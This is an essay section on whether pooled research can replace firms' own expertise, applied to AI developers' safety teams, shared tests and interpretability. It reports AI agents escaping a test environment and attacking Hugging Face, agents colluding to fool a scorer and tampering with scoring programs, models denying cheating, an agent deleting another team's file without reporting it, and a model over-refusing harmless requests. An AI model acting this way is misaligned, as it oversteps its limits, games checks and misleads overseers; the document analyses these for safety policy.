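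The gain was larger if the returning academic had been in the department longer or worked on similar subjects. This supports Cohen and Levinthal, because it suggests that outside knowledge spreads more easily through someone who already knows the organization. Returning academics told colleagues which topics had funding, how to frame a proposal and how the process worked. Many had reviewed proposals for the NSF before without a similar benefit to their colleagues, so a short visit may not be enough.

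Kolympiris and colleagues did not study firms, and advice on grants is presumably easier to pass on than a manufacturing process. Lending staff also cannot fully replace a firm's own experts, because the firm needs capable engineers to lend and colleagues who can use what they bring back.

### Acquisitions and training

An acquisition brings in a team whose members already know one another but still have to learn the buyer's products and routines. *Capturing the Real Value in High Tech Acquisitions* (1999) draws on 53 acquisitions by 24 large technology companies and recommends that buyers focus more on people than on products. A buyer that loses the team still owns the acquired patents, but may have nobody who can follow the next development in the field. All the companies studied chose to buy, so the cases cannot show whether building a team would have worked better.

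Hiring and training may work best together. Knudsen and Schleimer (2022), in *The role of prevailing individual absorptive capacity versus absorptive capacity development*, surveyed 335 Danish manufacturers. They found that, for new products, firms benefit from employees with the deepest possible knowledge of the relevant field. For product-related services, they recommend hiring people with more general knowledge and developing their ability to absorb new knowledge once they have joined the firm. The survey covers manufacturers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how a consortium member should staff a laboratory.

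### What AI systems can take over

In these studies, people mostly brought knowledge that one person can hold, such as how a former employer designed memory chips or how a funder chooses proposals. Hired staff did not arrive knowing how their new firm worked. An AI system also starts without the firm's unwritten knowledge, though it has a great deal of published knowledge.

Whether AI lowers δ, the difficulty of absorption, therefore depends on which step is difficult. The table gives invented figures for the engineer-days a firm needs to use one consortium finding, if AI cuts the time spent on the first three steps by 90% and does not change the others.

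| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant result | 5 | 0.5 |
| Understanding it | 15 | 1.5 |
| Reproducing it | 40 | 4 |
| Judging whether the firm should use it | 10 | 10 |
| Fitting it to the firm's own systems | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 46 |

The first two steps now take little effort when the research is published. A language model can search a large literature in minutes and, unlike a consortium's report, explain a paper at whatever level the reader needs, but it cannot find knowledge that nobody has written down.

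Reproducing a result is becoming easier where the experiment is a computer program. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of recent machine-learning papers by writing and running their own code, without using the original code. In the first published results, the best agent scored about 21%, but models have improved so much since then that this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now. The test also provides little evidence about fields where experiments need equipment. For example, an AI system might write the instructions for a new way of etching chips, but somebody still has to run the etching machine.

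PaperBench does not cover the last two steps. An AI system can help judge a finding if the firm gives it records of costs, machines and past failures, but a firm that relies on secrecy may hesitate to share them. Fitting the finding to a factory may mean stopping production for trials and persuading a department to change how it works. These steps are likely to stay expensive for longer, and they depend on knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm could not buy quickly.

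A firm with 1,000 engineer-days a year could use 10 findings without AI, spending 400 of those days judging and fitting them. With AI it could use almost 22, spending about 870 days judging and fitting them. It would then need more people who know its own business, even though each finding takes less work. If the consortium produced only 10 useful findings a year, the firm would need 460 days in total with AI and could cut its staff.

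If AI brings δ close to zero, firms no longer need their own laboratories in order to learn, and the case for pooling research becomes stronger, as in Leahy and Neary's model. But rivals can use the same AI systems, so firms that decide on their research separately might do less of it.

Automation could also weaken the judgement that firms still need, because engineers would get less practice. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study of students who wrote new computer programs by analogy with examples. Students did better when they understood why the examples worked. Engineers who receive a working reproduction from an AI system may likewise be unable to adapt it when factory conditions differ. A firm might have to let its engineers reproduce some findings themselves for practice, which would reduce the savings from AI.

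## Can pooled safety research replace an AI developer's own safety team?

AI developers do safety research to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or unintended behavior. Much of this work falls to in-house safety teams, which research and apply ways to make a developer's own models safe. If a consortium or non-profit did the research once and shared the results with everyone, developers might not need these teams.

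AI developers have begun to pool some safety work. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan a joint body to set safety standards and hope to launch it by early 2027. OpenAI's policy chief said in September 2026 that they had been working together on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). A standards body would presumably decide what a model has to achieve, while a research consortium would also have to find out how to achieve it.

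### Which safety work is hard to absorb?

**Shared test sets and software** are the easiest to use. A developer without safety researchers could have its ordinary engineers run a published test, or leave the testing to an outsider. Gray Swan, a security start-up, writes its own tests, runs them on models from many developers and publishes the scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A developer might learn from such a score that its model cheats in a fifth of runs, but not why, or whether a later improvement means the model has become more honest or better at hiding its cheating. The developer also cannot study the exact tasks its model failed, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

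Some tests are also dangerous to run. OpenAI had its own safety staff when, in July 2026, its agents escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer.

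**Published training methods** take more work. Good engineers who aren't safety researchers could follow a paper's method, but they might not notice its other effects on their model. Even written instructions to a model need testing. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) instructed 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but the instructions backfired in four models. A developer that copied them without testing would not know whether they backfired in its own model.

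**Interpretability techniques** are ways to work out what happens inside a model. One popular technique breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each tending to respond to one subject or idea. A developer without safety researchers could run the published software, but each model has its own features. Somebody has to find and label them again for every new model, and decide what it means if a feature linked to deception becomes active. Google DeepMind published a set of features in 2024 that saved other researchers the work of finding them, but only for its own Gemma 2 models.

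**Judgement about one's own model** is the hardest to get from outside. It involves deciding which failures matter, whether a test resembles what customers will do, and whether to release the model. These decisions depend on how the company trained the model and what went wrong with earlier ones, and much of that is secret or unwritten. A developer without safety researchers could pay for an outside opinion but would struggle to tell whether the outsider had asked the right questions. Outsiders can do some of this work if they get access. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, although that came after the harm.

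This ranking follows from the factors Cohen and Levinthal list as affecting how hard knowledge is to learn, particularly how well it fits the firm's needs and how much of it is written down. Nobody has measured δ for any of the four kinds of work.

### How one method moved from Anthropic to Meta

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a training method called context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The developer writes a prompt, such as sample conversations with a helpful and honest assistant, and trains the model to respond without it as it would if the prompt came before every request.

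Meta used context distillation two years later, as described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). The idea was easy to adopt because it takes only a couple of sentences to explain. But Meta had to write its own prompts, and it found that the method made the model worse at ordinary requests and more likely to refuse harmless ones. It therefore used the method only on requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. Some of those answers also got worse, so Meta kept a new answer only if a separate scoring model rated it safer than the old one.

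The scoring models took far more work than the borrowed method. Meta collected over a million human judgements, covering both helpfulness and safety, about which of two answers was better. It had to keep collecting them because a scoring model became less accurate as the model it scored changed. Shared research did help, since Meta also used comparisons that Anthropic had published.

A developer without safety researchers could have copied the method and missed the side effects. Customers would soon have complained if the model refused harmless requests, but they would have been much less likely to complain if it had become a little more willing to help a criminal. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore correct some of its mistakes in borrowing a safety method, but probably not the most dangerous ones.

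Meta had a large research laboratory, so this case cannot show how badly a company without one would have done. But it does suggest that most of the work of using a published method can come after someone has understood the paper.

### The case for in-house teams

Speed is one reason to keep an in-house safety team. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, has said that the company now trains models much faster and releases them at much shorter intervals, which makes it harder than ever to coordinate safety work (quoted in 苗, 2026, *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu). If a consortium takes a year to study a problem, its members may have replaced the models it studied before the report comes out.

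A consortium would also have trouble getting access to the models that matter most. Developers do much of their safety work on unreleased models, using training systems they keep secret from one another. They would have to either share both with the consortium or adapt its methods to their systems themselves.

Unwritten knowledge is harder to observe, but people who have it seem to be in demand. Jan Leike helped lead an OpenAI team that worked on controlling AI smarter than people, then moved to Anthropic in 2024 and built a team there on the same subject. Andrea Vallone, who had founded an OpenAI team on how models should behave, later joined Anthropic's alignment staff. If papers contained everything Anthropic needed to know, it would have had less reason to hire either of them, though it may have wanted them for their ability.

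AI systems that absorb research for a developer would help least with judgement, because the developer would be relying on one AI system to assess whether another, perhaps very similar, system was safe.

### The case for pooling

Shared tests let customers compare developers. If ten companies each write their own test for cheating, a customer cannot tell whether the company with the lowest score has the most honest model or the easiest test. Most public data on AI model safety still come from the developers' own evaluations, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

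Outside researchers can also be more independent than an in-house team, which has to criticise the products that fund its salaries. Noovo Info's *Licenciés par OpenAI, trois chercheurs l’appellent à ne pas créer d’IA au raisonnement illisible* (2026) reports that in October 2026, three researchers dismissed by OpenAI publicly urged the company not to build AI whose reasoning people cannot read. A research manager at the company replied that he fully agreed with their recommendations. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, people who can lose their jobs have to consider how they word such advice.

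Pooling doesn't guarantee independence, though. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to run their standards body without government oversight. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but according to Faisal it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Small developers have the most to gain from pooling safety research. The table uses invented figures to compare the staff a developer would need for each kind of work, alone and as one of ten consortium members.

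| Safety work | Staff needed alone | In-house staff needed with a consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets and software | 20 | 2 |
| Training methods | 30 | 12 |
| Interpretability | 30 | 16 |
| Judgement about own model | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

If the consortium employs 50 people to do the shared part, each member pays for 5 of them. Each member's total falls from 100 people to 55, so the ten members together save 450. A developer that can afford 60 people could cover all the work as a member but only three fifths of it alone. If it closed its own team and paid only its dues, however, it would have nobody to use the consortium's results. The saving depends on the figures in the last column, for which there is no evidence.

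### Should safety researchers leave the companies?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, has asked safety-minded researchers to leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety work inside these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. As an alternative, he offers LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025, which has no shareholders and aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October 2026.

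Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have "access to vastly more information and resources than the public". On Cohen and Levinthal's argument, they are also the people who could apply LawZero's findings to the companies' models. If most of them followed the advice, LawZero might discover more, but the companies might use less of what it found. This objection is much weaker if LawZero's own AI replaces the companies' models, since LawZero would then not depend on the companies to use its findings.

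Three weeks later, in *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander opposed the general advice to quit. He would prefer a worldwide pause in AI development but wants a plan in case there isn't one. In that plan, the leading companies that care about safety stop development together for as long as their joint lead over the others lasts, perhaps two months or six, and spend the time on safety research with the most advanced models. They need the best safety teams they can get before they stop.

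By Lee and Allen's figure, new technical staff take about two years to settle in, which supports this plan's timing. A company with a six-month lead would have to hire its team before the lead began, and researchers who had left years earlier might be slow to become useful again.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, answers that the plan works out much the same as a plain race. In both cases, people who think they are the good ones build dangerous AI quickly to gain time before others catch up. If that is right, a strong in-house team could make its company safer but the world more dangerous, because it would make the race easier to justify. Absorptive capacity doesn't address that objection, which is about what a company does with its ability.

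Researchers have moved both into and out of AI companies. Joe Carlsmith left a charitable funder to help design Claude's character (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR before Bengio's essay appeared (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). An evaluator that hires people from the companies should have a better idea of what to ask those companies. Such hiring would be the reverse of a consortium member lending an engineer and getting the engineer back.

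### Needing the ability without wanting it

In Cohen and Levinthal's account, firms learn because learning is profitable, but an AI developer keeps only part of the benefit of safety. If its model refuses to help somebody make a biological weapon, most of the people who benefit will never be its customers. A developer could therefore need a safety team to use shared research and still decide not to pay for one.

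We can use the earlier illustration of Cohen and Levinthal's model, with 100 units of outside knowledge, to see how much this matters. Suppose a unit of safety knowledge is worth 0.4 to everyone combined, and the developer keeps only a share of that value.

| Share the developer keeps | Its own research | Shared findings it absorbs | Shared findings it absorbs if a consortium doubles them |
|---|---|---|---|
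| All | 15.8 | 61% | 73% |
| Half | 5.8 | 37% | 55% |
| A quarter | 0.5 | 5% | 33% |
| A tenth | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A developer that keeps a quarter of the benefit does almost no research of its own and can use only 5% of what others share. A bigger consortium helps such a developer because there is more to learn. A developer that keeps a tenth hires nobody and would start hiring only once the shared findings passed 240 units. Shared research therefore cannot be relied on to reach the developers that care least about safety.

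Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that industry insiders told Axios the race between companies may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Benton thinks competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety because falling behind would harm it too much. When OpenAI closed Leike's team in 2024, Leike complained that computing power and other resources had gone to products. These are the views of critics and former employees, and companies' spending on safety would be better evidence.

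The share a developer keeps probably differs between kinds of safety. Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Customers will pay to avoid an agent like that, so a developer has a commercial reason to employ people who can prevent such behavior. It has much less commercial reason to learn how to prevent harm to strangers.

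A consortium could address the problem by paying for absorption as well as research. It might lend each member some of its own staff to adapt its methods to that member's models, much as SEMATECH's members lent it engineers. The developer would still have to give those staff access. A law that made developers pay for the harm their models do to others would address the cause more directly, because a careful developer would keep a larger share of the benefit from its safety work.

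### What explains the differences in cheating?

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. The rate for each of the 20 models tested is an average over 25 scenarios. The table combines the rates that Gray Swan, InternetUA and Faisal report for eight of the models.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
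| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

All these developers can read the same published research on cheating, yet the highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Some developers apparently lack the ability or the will to use the published methods, or have models on which the methods don't work.

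OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places, but that may not mean those companies have the most capable safety staff, because staff capability cannot easily explain the differences between a company's own models. Google's rates, for example, run from 8.0% to 62.8%. Its safety researchers may have learned a lot between Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4, but Neon and Hydrogen belong to the same generation, and Gray Swan's reports on them are dated only six days apart.

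Effort is a more likely explanation for these differences. A company with capable safety staff may assign most of them to its most important model, leaving less time for the others. Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, so 3.8 Flash may have received less attention. This is a guess, since we cannot tell from Google's rates alone how it divided its staff.

A model's strength could also raise or lower how often it cheats. A stronger model can do more tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat, but it is also better at finding loopholes. OpenAI's cheaper Sol cheats about as rarely as Astra, so a low rate does not seem to require a company's strongest model. Harder tasks may make all of them cheat more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the British government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models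 on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, and that most would not admit it when asked.

The ranking also changes with the problem. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Companies have probably learned to deal with different problems, or have chosen to work on different ones. If each company had one level of ability and applied it evenly, the same companies should lead on both tests.

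Small gaps in the table may not reflect real differences. There are 25 scenarios, so always cheating in one of them adds 4 points to a model's rate. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which makes its rate hard to tell apart from Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between 8.0% and 62.8% is far too large to dismiss this way.

To separate the three explanations, a researcher would need to know how many hours of safety work went into each model and how often it could do the tasks honestly. Comparing two equally strong models from one company would show the effect of effort if they had received different amounts of safety work. A comparison across companies, between equally strong models that had received the same amount, would reveal more about the companies' ability.

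### What has happened to safety teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff repeatedly (dates from 苗). It set up Leike's team in July 2023 and closed it in May 2024. In September 2024 it set up a smaller team called Mission Alignment, which it closed in February 2026, moving the six members into research and product teams. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, the sixth senior safety leader to leave in two years. The safety staff now report to Mia Glaese, vice-president for research and safety.

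Anthropic has lost people as well. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both companies resigned publicly in one week of February 2026. Benton left Anthropic that summer.

Closing a team does not necessarily reduce a company's ability to use safety research. Chen said the new reporting line would involve safety staff earlier and more directly in decisions about models and releases. This partly fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that people throughout a firm should be able to recognise and use outside findings. In Zahra and George's terms, OpenAI may have gained some realized absorptive capacity but lost some potential capacity, since nobody in a product team has the job of following the whole field. It may also have made its safety staff less independent of the people whose products they assess.

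Public figures on the size of safety teams are scarce, and Mission Alignment's six members are a poor guide to how many people at OpenAI work on safety. Headcounts would help, especially if companies divided them by kind of work and included people outside the official teams. Data on how long each developer takes to adopt a method that another has published, and how much of the work it must redo, would be more useful. With dates for several methods and companies, a researcher could check whether OpenAI became slower to adopt outside methods after it broke up a team, or whether developers with few safety researchers were slower all along.
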